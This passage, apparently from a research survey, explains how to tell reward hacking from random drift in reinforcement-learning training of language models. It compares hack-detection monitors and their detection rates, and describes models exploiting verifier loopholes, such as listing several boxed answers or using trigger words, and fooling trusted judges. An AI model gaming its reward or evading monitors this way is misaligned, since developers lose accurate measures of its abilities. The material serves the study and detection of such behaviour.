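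Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, use gradients to detect reward hacking, in a method called GRIFT. For each response, GRIFT calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make that response more likely, and compresses the result into a short list of numbers. It then sorts the responses into two groups by the similarity of their gradients, and a strong language model labels each group by inspecting 16 examples.

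Both papers report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged responses that really are hacks with the share of hacks that the monitor flags. If a monitor flags 100 responses, 80 of them hacks, and misses another 20 hacks, its F1 score is 0.8. These are approximate results from the two papers:

| Task | Study | Transcript monitor | TRACE | GRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, answer disguised in the prompt | Wang, Joshi and colleagues | 0.7 | Nearly 1.0 | Not tested |
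| Programming, solution in the prompt | Wang, Joshi and colleagues | Below 0.1 | 0.6 | Not tested |
| Programming, solution in the prompt | Wang, Pham and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Multiple-choice logic questions | Wang, Pham and colleagues | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

GRIFT has the advantage of the labelled examples, which the other two methods don't use. It also gets worse once more than 90% of responses are hacks, because the sorting method favours groups of similar size. The transcript monitors were Qwen2.5 models with 32 or 72 billion parameters, so newer ones may do better. But *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that even GPT-5.2 detected only 45% of hacks when it examined one record of a programming session at a time. Its detection rate rose to 63% when it could compare several. (*Checking the Checkers* gives these figures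 as averaged F1 scores.)

Wang, Hao and colleagues tested whether an auditing agent could identify when hacking began in six of their runs with planted faults. The agent had access to the prompts, responses, grading criteria and total scores, but not to the separate bonus that the model was exploiting. It located the start of hacking better than general-purpose coding agents, which often recognized hacking but dated it too early or too late. All six runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without hacking.

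Finally, some monitors examine a model's activations, the internal signals it computes while writing. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained a classifier to tell their activations apart. They tested the classifier on other copies fine-tuned on mixtures containing 5% to 90% hacking examples. Across three model families, its F1 scores on these copies ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, measured against GPT-4o's judgements. The models learned to hack from examples rather than through reinforcement learning, and the classifier may partly have learned other differences between the two sets of examples, such as writing style.

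### What the monitors would show under random rewards

A brief search of the preprint literature found no study that tested these monitors on a model trained with random rewards, so the predictions below are inferences from how each monitor works.

| What the monitor measures | When a model hacks | Under random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Rises | Stays near the coin's probability |
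| Training reward minus true reward | Grows | Shrinks if accuracy rises, grows if accuracy falls |
| Exploits in transcripts | Become more common | Have no advantage over other behaviour |
| Reward after part of the reasoning (TRACE) | Becomes high early on | Stays at the coin's probability |
| Activations linked to known exploits | Become stronger | Move only by chance or through the optimizer's bias |

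If a fair coin decides each reward and each step has 1,024 rollouts, the average training reward falls between 0.47 and 0.53 about 95% of the time, whether the model is improving or collapsing. An alarm set to go off at three standard errors above 0.5 would still have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm in 300 steps.

The gap between training and true reward changes with accuracy, but in a misleading way. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain of 21.4 points on MATH-500 would have taken the gap from roughly zero to −0.21. For a model that drops from 20.5% to 5%, the gap grows from about 0.30 to 0.45, as it would if the model were hacking. A developer who looked only at the gap might therefore search for an exploit that doesn't exist. A monitor that also required the training reward to rise would not raise an alert.

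TRACE would show no change if it used the coin-toss reward. The answer has the same chance of a reward wherever TRACE cuts off the reasoning, so the curve is flat and the area under it is 0.5 both before and after training. If a developer scored answers with an answer key instead, the area could grow when training brings out memorized answers, because a model needs little reasoning to reach an answer it has memorized. This would look like a learned shortcut, although the reward had not favoured it.

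Transcript monitors might also raise false alarms. Wang, Joshi and colleagues found that their monitor relied mostly on logical errors in the reasoning, and a model that drifts towards worse mathematics will make more of these errors. A monitor might similarly flag Qwen2.5-Math-7B for writing programs and predicting their output without running them, although the model already did this before training.

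The results of gradient and activation monitors are harder to predict. GRIFT always divides the responses into two groups, so without any hacking it might separate those that use code from those that don't, and whoever labels the groups would have to recognize that neither is cheating. An activation monitor's score could also rise or fall as the model drifts. But random rewards wouldn't push the model towards the known exploits, so a clear rise in the score in every run would be surprising.

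### Losses behind a steady average

A model can get worse at many problems while its average accuracy rises. Suppose its success rate rises from 60% to 100% on six problems and falls from 50% to zero on four others. Its average rises from 56% to 60%, even though it can no longer solve four of the problems and hasn't learned to solve any new ones.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found this pattern when they tracked individual problems during majority-vote training. These are their results for MATH-500:

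| Model | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Problems degraded | Problems newly learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.9% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.2% | 81.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% | 89.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The overall figures mentioned earlier, 21.6% lost and 0.7% newly learned, combine the three models' results on MATH-500 and AIME 2025. Most of the losses come from Llama, which accounts for 269 of the 342 degraded problems on MATH-500, while Qwen3-4B accounts for only four.

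"Lost" may also be too strong a word. Lin and colleagues describe the degraded problems both as having lower accuracy and as having gone from correct to incorrect. Llama apparently still solved many of them some of the time, because its final average was 52.1%. If it had failed them on every attempt, its average could have been at most 46.2%, even if it had solved all the remaining problems every time.

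These rewards came from a majority vote, which reinforces a wrong answer once it becomes the most common one. Random rewards don't do this, so the 21.6% figure doesn't estimate their effect. But an average can hide gains and losses on individual problems under any reward, and random rewards do nothing to preserve a model's ability to solve problems it could solve before.

A model may also lose skills that the test doesn't cover. *Checking the Checkers* reports that training with an unreliable verifier lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of school science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%. The verifier was often wrong, but its rewards weren't random. Still, a developer who monitored only the training task could have missed most of the damage.

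Average accuracy can also hide narrower behaviour. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on correct rewards, with and without the upper clipping limit. Average accuracy over four mathematics tests was almost the same, at 38.0% with the limit and 38.2% without it, but the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right was 53.5% with the limit and 58.5% without it. With three runs of each kind, this difference is suggestive but not conclusive. Random rewards with the usual clipping limits also tend to lower entropy, so they could cause a similar narrowing.

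### Measuring drift directly

To detect these changes, a developer can compare the trained model with the one that training started from. The KL divergence gives an overall distance:

$$D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big],$$

where π₀ is the starting model. In practice, one samples responses from the trained model and calculates how much more likely they are under that model than under the original.

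This distance rises whenever the distribution of responses changes, but it doesn't indicate whether the change matters. If a model goes from using code in 80% of its responses to 95%, that change contributes about 0.09. If it used to open with each of two equivalent phrases half the time and now uses one of them 99% of the time, that contributes about 0.64. Wang, Joshi and colleagues found that the divergence rose in much the same way whether or not their models were hacking. Response length didn't distinguish the hacking models from the others either. Divergence and length can therefore help measure drift, but they are poor indicators of hacking.

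Entropy also changes with some kinds of drift, but it can stay the same when a model's preference reverses. For example, a model that uses code 80% of the time has the same entropy for that choice as one that uses it 20% of the time. *Checking the Checkers* advises against treating entropy as a sign of healthy training.

Counts of specific behaviours are easier to interpret than an overall distance. A developer might record how often the model writes code, changes language, repeats itself or fails to finish, using the same prompts before and after training. Counting only covers behaviours that someone thought to count, so it complements the distance measure. Some of the prompts should come from outside the training task, because a model may change on those without visibly changing on the training questions.

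Measuring gains and losses on individual problems takes many attempts at each. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem and gets one attempt before training and one after, about a quarter of the problems will go from right to wrong by chance, even if the model hasn't changed. On a 500-problem test, that means about 125 apparent losses and as many gains. With 64 attempts per problem before and after training, the standard error of each measured solve rate is about six percentage points, so a large drop on a single problem can be distinguished from noise. Testing the starting model twice shows roughly how many losses to expect from sampling alone.

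Lin and colleagues also propose the flip rate, which can be computed without knowing the correct answers. It is the share of problems whose most common answer changes from one step to the next. In a majority-vote run with Llama, it rose at first and then dropped sharply before accuracy fell, as the model settled on its answers. Nobody seems to have tested it on random rewards. A low flip rate there would mean that the answers had stabilized, but they could still be wrong.

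Developers should also compare several runs, looking at the spread of the final scores and the size of each run's change as well as the average. If one run gains ten points and another loses ten, the average change is zero even though each run changed by ten points. The OLMo 2 runs in *Probe with Participation Trophies* varied about that much.

A developer can calculate divergence, entropy and flip rate from the training record and the saved models. Under random rewards, however, the answer key doesn't affect the training record, so the developer needs outside evidence to tell whether the model has improved.

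### Would a good transcript monitor notice the change?

By reading the transcripts, a capable enough language model could probably notice some important changes that today's monitors miss. If the share of responses with code rises from 65% to 95%, comparing 100 responses from before training with 100 from after makes the difference obvious. An auditor that could see the reward for each response might also notice that equally good answers get different scores, and conclude that the reward is random.

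But this differs from the usual task of a transcript monitor, which is to read a response and judge whether it contains cheating. A single correct solution written in code looks normal, and the change shows only in how often such solutions appear. To detect it, the monitor needs responses from the starting model and instructions to look for any difference, not only for exploits. Monitors did better when they compared programming sessions, which suggests that comparison helps, although in that benchmark they were still looking for hacks.

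Some losses don't show up in the transcripts. If training consists entirely of mathematics problems, a monitor can't detect from the responses that the model has become worse at answering science questions. It would also miss the loss of unusual solutions that the model no longer produces, unless it had enough earlier samples to compare against.

Even a monitor that detects a change in a model's behavior may not reveal the cause. Suppose a model starts opening every answer with "Certainly!". The transcripts could look the same whether a faulty verifier rewarded that word or the model drifted into using it while training with random rewards.

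## How to tell the two cases apart in a training run

A developer can look for the cause of a change in a model's behavior by altering one part of the training run and training again. For example, a model might start opening every answer with "Certainly!" If it learned the habit because a faulty verifier gave extra reward for that word, the habit should not develop when the model is retrained with the verifier fixed. If the model drifted into the habit without extra reward for it, the habit should be about as likely to develop with the fixed verifier. Both causes can operate in the same run while the model is also learning the task, so one test is rarely enough.

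### Why behaviour alone does not decide

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on random rewards, the share of its answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points. Qwen3-1.7B-Base also began answering in code when Egashira and colleagues trained it with a verifier that accepted any response containing "python", but its accuracy on decimal sums fell from 20.6% to 0.6%. Charts of how often each model wrote code would look much the same, so they would not distinguish the two cases.

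A change in accuracy doesn't show whether a run is a case of drift or hacking, because accuracy depends on how well code works for that model on that task, whatever made the code more common. The runs where accuracy rose with drift and fell with hacking used different models on different tasks. When Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for writing "python", its use of code and its accuracy both rose, as they had under random rewards.

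The other runs in Egashira and colleagues' experiment are better evidence of the cause. They used the same task, but the published examples from runs with a perfect verifier or the "Certainly" trigger contain no code. The behaviour therefore changed with the reward, which it can't do when rewards are random.

### Tests that need no new training

The easiest test is to rescore the saved rollouts with a trusted verifier. If the model is exploiting a fault in the reward, the training reward rises while the trusted score stalls or falls. If both rise, the model may be learning from the reward, but drift that happens to improve its answers would also raise both scores, because a mostly accurate verifier rewards correct answers however the model came to write them.

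Egashira and colleagues calculated the trusted score from the 256 rollouts that each training step produced anyway. They went through the questions only once, so the model was always answering new ones. At 50% accuracy, 256 independent rollouts give a standard error of about three percentage points, and averaging over ten steps reduces it to about one.

Two checkers can disagree without any hacking. *Checking the Checkers* reports that four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in equivalent forms. A growing gap is therefore better evidence of hacking than a large one, and reading some of the disputed responses is better still. The trusted verifier may also have faults that the model can exploit. In one study the survey describes, models trained against reasoning judges learned to fool the trusted judge as well.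 Polling several judges helps less than one might expect, because nine leading models made such similar errors that their votes together were worth about two independent ones.

A developer should also compare the starting model with the trained model, each under its best prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to the random-reward experiment, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt without any training, nearly as much as random rewards did. If most of a gain disappears in this comparison, training mainly made up for a bad prompt. The developer should choose both prompts using problems outside the test set, since the best of many prompts will score well partly by luck.

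Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6 raised untrained OLMo3-7B's score on the decimal sums from 16.2% to 28.3%, so the developer should also evaluate each model at the temperature where it scores best.

Testing on problems written after the model's training data ended can show whether a gain depends on memorized answers, which may explain much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on MATH-500. A missing gain proves little by itself, because the new problems may also be harder or need skills that training didn't affect. But if a run trained on correct answers improves on the new problems and the random-reward run doesn't, the test was at least able to detect an improvement.

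Contamination is hard to rule out by checking a list of training sources. Chen and colleagues judged their training questions clean because the datasets were not among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but copies of a problem can also enter the training data through ordinary web pages. Asking the model to complete a truncated problem is a more direct test if the missing part is long enough. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that even Llama3.1-8B, which shows little sign of having memorized the test, could finish 17.8% of MATH-500 problems word for word from the first 80% of the text, probably because some endings were easy to guess.

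### Replacing the reward

None of these tests measures how much a model would have changed without useful feedback. To find out, the developer can train the same starting model again with coin tosses in place of the verifier, keeping the prompts, data filters, batch sizes, number of updates and clipping limits the same. A behaviour that came from drift should appear in the coin-toss runs about as often as before, while one that came from an exploit should no longer spread, except through drift.

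Setting the coin to the original run's average reward is a reasonable start, but two runs with the same average can train the model by very different amounts. Suppose a model always solves half of its problems and never solves the others. The average reward is 0.5, but all rollouts in a group get the same reward, so the verifier's rewards produce no updates. With a fair coin and groups of 16, almost every group contains both rewards and produces an update.

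A yoked control is a second training run that reuses the original run's rewards. It uses the same prompts in the same order, and each rollout gets the reward that the corresponding rollout got in the original run, regardless of what the new rollout contains. The design comes from experiments in which two dogs received the same electric shocks but only one could stop them. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) applied it to pairs of copies of Qwen3-0.6B.

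The copies played a game in which they answered A or B twice. In each of eight pairs, one copy had a 90% chance of a reward for answering B and then A, and a 10% chance for any other sequence. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. The copies whose answers affected their rewards answered B and then A in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, compared with 634 for the other copies.

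The twins' behavior changed too, because Schulz also deducted 0.2 points whenever any copy answered B first. That penalty still depended on each twin's own answers, and the twins learned to avoid it, answering A both times in 2,369 plays. The same thing could happen in a language-model run that keeps a length penalty or a format bonus. To remove all feedback, a developer has to yoke the total score, including any such penalties and bonuses.

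Yoked rewards differ from coin tosses because the answer key affects which prompts produced mixed rewards in the original run, and so which prompts the control trains on most. Within a prompt, though, every response has the same chance of a reward. A coin with a fixed probability is therefore the right control for a claim that the reward contained no information about correctness. A yoked control is better for estimating how much of a particular run's change depended on the link between responses and rewards.

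The two copies also train on different responses, since each writes its own. To remove this difference, Schulz ran another experiment in which both copies trained on the same prewritten answers and received the same number of rewards. The rewards depended on the answers for only one copy, and that copy later learned a new task faster. The models and tasks were small, but the result suggests that two runs with equal test scores can still differ in ways that affect later training.

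A short run in which every response gets a reward of zero is also worthwhile. If the model still changes, some other part of the training program is affecting it.

### Closing or moving the loophole

A developer who suspects a particular loophole can test for it most directly by closing it and training again from the starting model. Behaviour that depended on the loophole should then not develop, while drift should continue much as before. Continuing from the trained model is less informative, because even a perfect verifier does not penalise a harmless phrase, and a habit can persist after the reward that created it is removed.

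Moving the loophole gives stronger evidence than closing it, because a model that is exploiting the loophole should learn a new behaviour as well as lose the old one. If a verifier accepts any response containing "Certainly", the developer can change the word to "Naturally" and see whether the opening of the model's responses changes too. The developer can also make the trigger less reliable. Egashira and colleagues found that training with the "Certainly" trigger improved as the trigger worked less often, as one would expect if the reward caused the problem.

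A negative result is harder to interpret. The model may never produce the new trigger, or it may find another fault after the developer fixes the known one. Repairing a real verifier can also take several rounds. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, for a set of Python problems with weak unit tests, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed only about half of the reward that went to wrong programs.

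### More runs and more models

Final scores can vary widely between random-reward runs, so the developer needs several runs of each kind and should report the individual results as well as the average. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, the average gain at one OLMo 2 checkpoint was 26.8 points, but most of it came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

Hacking can vary just as much between runs. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which retraining a judge cut the average number of wrongly accepted responses from 655 to 42 over ten runs. The median fell only from 168 to 40, so a few bad runs accounted for much of the original average. If a model finds an exploit in half of all runs, there is a one in eight chance that three runs will include no case of it.

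Pairing the runs makes small experiments more useful. In Schulz's button game, the copy with control learned the later task faster in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.02 points. If control made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to favour either copy, and all eight would agree only 0.8% of the time (2 in 256). Language-model runs can also be paired by using the same starting model, prompts and data order.

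Repeating the experiment on another model family is a good way to test how general a result is, but a poor way to find its cause, because either kind of gain can disappear. Gains from drift often disappear because the new model has different default behaviors, and an exploit can disappear because the new model never produces the trigger, as happened with "python" in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Even useful rewards may not transfer. Shao and colleagues tested majority-vote training on the test questions and single-example training on ten models. Both methods consistently helped Qwen models but often failed on others.

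Here is what each test should show if the change comes entirely from one cause:

| Test | Exploit | Drift | Learning from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted verifier on the same rollouts | Training reward rises; trusted score stalls or falls | Trusted score may rise or fall, and an accurate verifier's reward moves with it | Both rise |
| Best prompt for the starting model | No true gain to explain | Gain may mostly disappear | Some gain remains |
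| Problems newer than the training data | No true gain to explain | Gain often shrinks | Some gain remains |
| Coin tosses or yoked rewards | Behaviour stops spreading | Change persists on average | Gain disappears |
| Loophole closed or moved, training restarted | Behaviour disappears or follows the reward | Little difference | Gain remains or grows |
| More runs | Same exploit in the runs that find it | Results vary widely, unless the optimizer favours one direction | Most runs improve |
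| Another model family | Returns if the model can produce the trigger | Often disappears or reverses | Usually returns, but may be smaller |

### An invented run with more than one cause

In an invented example, a developer trains a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions for 300 steps. The training reward climbs steadily, entropy falls and responses get longer. The model's score on a separate test, which uses the same checker, rises from 41% to 72%. Learning, drift or an exploit could each explain all of these changes.

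The developer scores the test responses again with a stricter checker that counts only the last boxed answer. The starting model gets 40% and the trained model 58%. Most of the disputed responses contain several boxed answers, and the original checker accepts a response if any of them is right. The model has clearly learned to collect undeserved reward, but its true accuracy has also risen by 18 percentage points.

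To find out where those 18 points came from, the developer trains the starting model eight times with each of three rewards. These are the average results:

| Reward | Original checker | Stricter checker | Responses with several boxed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41% | 40% | 3% |
| Original checker | 72% | 58% | 34% |
| Yoked to the original runs | 51% | 50% | 4% |
| Stricter checker | 63% | 62% | 2% |

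Lists of answers become common only when they earn a reward, so drift can't explain them. The gap between the two checkers grew from one point to 14, so the lists account for 13 of the 31 points of apparent gain. Another ten appear even in the yoked runs, where responses had no effect on rewards. The remaining eight seem to depend on feedback about which responses are right.

These shares are estimates. The yoked runs end anywhere from 37% to 61%, so the 95% confidence interval for their average gain of ten points is about 3 to 17. If the original runs vary half as much, the interval for the remaining eight points is about 1 to 15. The subtraction also assumes that the original runs drifted as much as the yoked ones, but useful feedback could have strengthened or suppressed the same habits.

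The developer then gives every model its best prompt. With the stricter checker, the starting model now scores 48%, the yoked models 51% and the models trained with the original checker 59%. A better prompt could therefore provide most of the gain in the yoked runs. On newly written problems, the scores are 30%, 31% and 37%, so most of the improvement that depended on feedback carries over.

The model exploited the checker, drifted in a way that mostly made up for a bad prompt, and learned some mathematics. Fixing the checker stops the model from listing answers and may raise true accuracy by a few more points, though eight runs are too few to be sure of a difference that small.

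### What to report

*Checking the Checkers*, published in October 2026, proposes a list of what studies of imperfect verifiers should report. Most of it helps with this diagnosis:

| Subject | What to report | Use in telling the causes apart |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Its version and settings, and the test's grader separately | Shows whether one fault could inflate both scores |
| Verifier errors | Both error rates, or J, on the model's own responses at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or systematic; results of deliberate attacks on model-based verifiers | A rising false-positive rate suggests an exploit |
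| Training | A trusted score beside the training reward; final and best checkpoints; variation between runs; success in one attempt and in several | Separates true gains from false ones, and typical runs from lucky ones |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; random-reward and format-reward baselines; newer problems and a contamination check; results by problem and category | Estimates how much of a gain depends on feedback, formatting or memory |
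| Rewards without labels | How often the rewards are right, as well as the labels | Shows when agreement is replacing correctness |
| Data | Checked reference answers, training examples without hacking, and published verdicts and code | Lets other researchers score the same responses again |

The most useful items for telling the two cases apart are the trusted score, the random-reward baseline and the variation between runs. The recommendation to use more than one model family addresses a gap in the research, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that train a model use Qwen.

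Comparing a model's success over several attempts before and after training can show how little training has added. On Egashira and colleagues' decimal sums, training with a perfect verifier roughly quadrupled Qwen3-1.7B-Base's single-attempt accuracy. But the untrained model, sampled at a temperature of 0.6, answered 93.8% of questions correctly at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% for the trained model. Training made the model much more reliable without increasing the number of questions it could solve within 16 attempts.

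The list omits two of the tests described here: retraining with a suspected loophole closed or moved, and testing the starting model under its best prompt. A random-reward baseline partly makes up for the missing prompt test because it can show that a gain doesn't need feedback, but it can't show that a different prompt would have produced the same gain without training.

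## What goes wrong when the two are confused

A developer who confuses drift with hacking may credit a reward with teaching the model something it could not have taught, fix a verifier that did no harm, or trust one that does harm. Each mistake combines a true observation with a plausible but false premise.

### "The score rose, so the reward taught the skill"

This inference assumes that the scores before and after training measure the same skill, and that only the reward could have caused the difference. The second assumption failed in the coin-toss experiment, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 after training on rewards that could not favour right answers. Shao and colleagues warn in their revised abstract that large gains can come from random rewards and "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

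A model's improvement can be mismeasured even when the reward is correct. In May 2025, Chandak and colleagues examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including the coin-toss paper, the one on training with a single example and three on confidence rewards. They compared each paper's starting scores with those published by the model's developer or by a standardized evaluation. Most of the papers had reported much lower starting scores, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly. They suggest possible causes including badly parsed answers, unsuitable sampling temperatures, short output limits and prompts without worked examples.

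The coin-toss paper reports a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the standardized evaluation gives 64.3%. Measured from the higher score, the gain from random rewards is 6.5 points instead of 21.4, and the gain from correct answers is 14.2 instead of 29.1. Random rewards then produce less than half the improvement that correct answers do, instead of almost three quarters.

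This calculation isn't quite fair, because it tests the starting model and the trained model differently. A better evaluation might raise both scores equally, which would leave the original gain unchanged. When a reader raised this objection, the essay's writers accepted the milder conclusion that the papers had not provided enough evidence for their claims.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* says that the coin-toss results hold across several prompts. But the untrained model scored 49.4% with Qwen's default prompt and 63.2% with one from SimpleRL-Zoo, another reinforcement-learning project. After the same training, runs with the two prompts reached similar accuracy. The original gain therefore depends heavily on a low starting score.

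Unreadable answers explain only part of that low score. The prompt with the highest share of readable answers (93.1%) gave an accuracy of 61.6%. Irrelevant placeholder text gave 68.8%, although only 84.1% of its answers were readable.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, isolated the effect of answer format by scoring the same responses twice. In one example, a multiple-choice question asks for a runner's average speed. Qwen2.5-7B ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while a version trained by reinforcement learning puts B in a `\boxed{}`. A grading program that reads only boxed answers marks the first response wrong and the second right.

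Lyu calls the gain according to such a program g_rep, and the gain according to a program that reads stated answers in either place g_fix. The share of the reported gain that comes from format is then

$$\frac{g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}}{g_{\text{rep}}}.$$

On 500 science questions from the ARC-Challenge test, the gain was 30.6 points when scored by the box-reading program and 9.8 when scored by the other program, so format accounted for 68% of the gain. Lyu repeated the comparison on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics with four pairs of models, each a 7B base model and a version trained with verifiable rewards. The average gain was 22.5 points with the box-reading program and 4.0 with the other, so format accounted for 82% of it. When language models read a sample of the responses instead, format accounted for 77%.

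These percentages apply only to particular combinations of model, prompt and scoring program. On the ARC-Challenge responses, the gain was only 1.0 point when the scoring program also looked for letters in the text. For a 32B model trained with a different recipe, the format share was about 2%, with a confidence interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Lyu also used new prompts and did not reproduce any published evaluation.

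On MATH-500, the base models already boxed almost every answer that Lyu's program could read, so the format gain was close to zero. The result therefore doesn't explain the coin-toss gain, but it does show that a reward based on correct answers can produce a large apparent improvement in other subjects with little change in the answers themselves.

### "The reward was wrong and the behaviour changed, so the model hacked it"

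The mistake here is to assume that a known fault in the verifier must have caused the change in the model's behaviour during training, even if both the fault and the change are real.

The field's vocabulary makes this mistake easier to make. In their review of older reinforcement learning work, Chen and colleagues use "spurious rewards" both for signals that researchers add deliberately to encourage exploration and for accidental ones that lead to reward hacking. Someone who learns that a reward was "spurious" could therefore reasonably expect an exploit.

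Suppose a developer trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a faulty verifier, notices that the model now writes code in nearly every answer, and concludes that it is hacking the reward. The developer spends two weeks fixing the verifier and trains the model again. Code may well spread again, because Shao and colleagues found that it also became much more common when they rewarded correct answers, and only later declined. A developer who still believes the model is hacking will conclude that the verifier has another fault and keep looking for it.

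An unrelated fix can also appear to work, because a behavior that spreads by drift in only some runs may be missing from the next run by chance.

One easy check is to compare the rewards of responses that show the behaviour, such as writing code, with those of other responses to the same prompts. If responses with code earn no more than those without it, the verifier isn't favouring code. If they earn more, the code may be exploiting a fault in the verifier or producing more right answers, and the developer needs a trusted verifier to tell which.

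Better verifiers can still help, but often only modestly. *Checking the Checkers* reports that xVerify, which is far more accurate than a widely used mathematics checker, improved training results by only 0.8 points. Another system, which combined rules with a model, gained 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time. If the change the developer noticed came from drift, even a perfect verifier may not remove it.

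The opposite mistake is to dismiss an exploit as drift because the starting model already produced the behavior. Training can only reinforce an exploit that already appears in some responses, as "reason step by" did in the arithmetic experiment, so finding it in the starting model doesn't rule out a flaw in the verifier.

### "Training tolerates noisy rewards, so an imperfect verifier will do"

Lv and colleagues' 2025 experiment is the best-known evidence that a faulty verifier is good enough. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on MATH-500 when the rewards were flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% without flips. This result applies to an ordinary faulty verifier only if its errors resemble random flips.

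Training tolerates random errors only up to a point. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, in code-generation experiments, flipping the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups of responses lowered the best validation reward by less than 2 points, while flipping them for 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In another study, which used independent flips, a penalty for moving away from the starting model and no clipping, performance fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

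The loss in Lv's experiment may also seem small partly because the starting score was low. The untrained model solved only 4.82% of the problems there, but *Reasoning or Memorization?* measured 67.6% for the same model without its chat template. Much of the climb to 72% may therefore have come from learning to give a complete, readable answer. Measured from 4.82%, clean rewards added about 71 points, which makes a loss of four points to noise look minor. Measured from 67.6%, clean rewards added about 8.3 points and noisy ones about 4.4, so the noise removed nearly half of the gain. This is a rough estimate because the two evaluations differ.

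Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied more structured errors. They started from the wrong-answer labels that Shao and colleagues had collected from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own responses. In a sample of 20 labels, eight were actually correct. After checking the rest with language models and inspecting samples by hand, they kept 12,769 problems whose labels were wrong.

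Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on those labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC than the same model trained on clean labels. It did no better than a model rewarded only for using `\boxed{}`. It beat the untrained model with one attempt per problem, but with several attempts it solved up to 6.1 percentage points fewer problems.

Zhu and Kang's conclusion that the earlier claims of robustness are invalid seems too strong for the wrong-answer experiment. Shao's wrong-answer run had finished 5.0 points behind the run with correct answers, and removing the accidentally correct labels widened the gap to 9.0. If correct labels added roughly 29 points in both experiments, labels that were all wrong would still have added about 20. The new result does weaken the claim that models learn mathematics from wrong labels, because a reward for formatting did equally well.

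The scores alone don't show that wrong labels are worse than random flips, either. When half the labels were wrong, the MATH-500 score was a little over three points lower, while Lv and colleagues' model failed to learn at all when they flipped the rewards for half the questions. But a flip changes a question's rewards more drastically, because it rewards every wrong answer, while a wrong label rewards only one.

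Each wrong label acts as a systematic false positive that rewards one particular answer. The model already tends to give that answer, and training makes it more likely to give it. Zhu and Kang found that the average training reward was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with clean ones, while policy entropy fell by 9%. Flipped rewards instead spread the positive advantages on a question over whatever wrong answers the model produces.

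The word "random" can also be misleading. In another experiment, Zhu and Kang replaced each label with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, which lowered accuracy by between 6.7 and 27.8 points from where the model started. The labels are random, but the reward still depends on the response. If the label is 617, only responses that answer 617 earn a reward, whereas a coin toss would assign rewards regardless of the answer.

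People make structured errors too. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Across five base models, training on the original examples gave results 5% to 12% worse than training on the corrected ones.

#### Why corrections for random noise fail

If a verifier's error rates are known and its errors are random, one can correct the rewards. One method, called backward correction, replaces each reward r with

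$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \delta_{FP}}{J}.$$

On average, the corrected reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, as it would be with a perfect verifier. GRPO's normalization would cancel this correction, because subtracting a constant from every reward and dividing by a positive constant leaves the advantages unchanged. The correction therefore has to come after normalization. Egashira and colleagues describe one such correction as effectively a change in learning rate, which can speed up training that random errors have slowed.

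This doesn't help with wrong labels, as an invented example shows. A model gives 16 responses to each of two questions, A and B, and four of the responses to each are right. The label for A is correct, but the label for B is a wrong answer that six of the responses to B give. Over both questions, the verifier accepts 6 of 24 wrong responses and rejects 4 of 8 right ones. The false-positive rate is therefore 0.25, the false-negative rate is 0.5, and J is 0.25.

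| Question | Responses | Reward | Corrected reward | Reward it should get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 right | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A | 12 wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 4 right | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 6 matching the wrong label | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 6 other wrong answers | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The corrected rewards correctly average 1 over all right responses and 0 over all wrong ones. But on question B they still give the wrong label a higher score, by a wider margin than before. The correction fails even though it uses the exact error rates, because all the errors are on one question.

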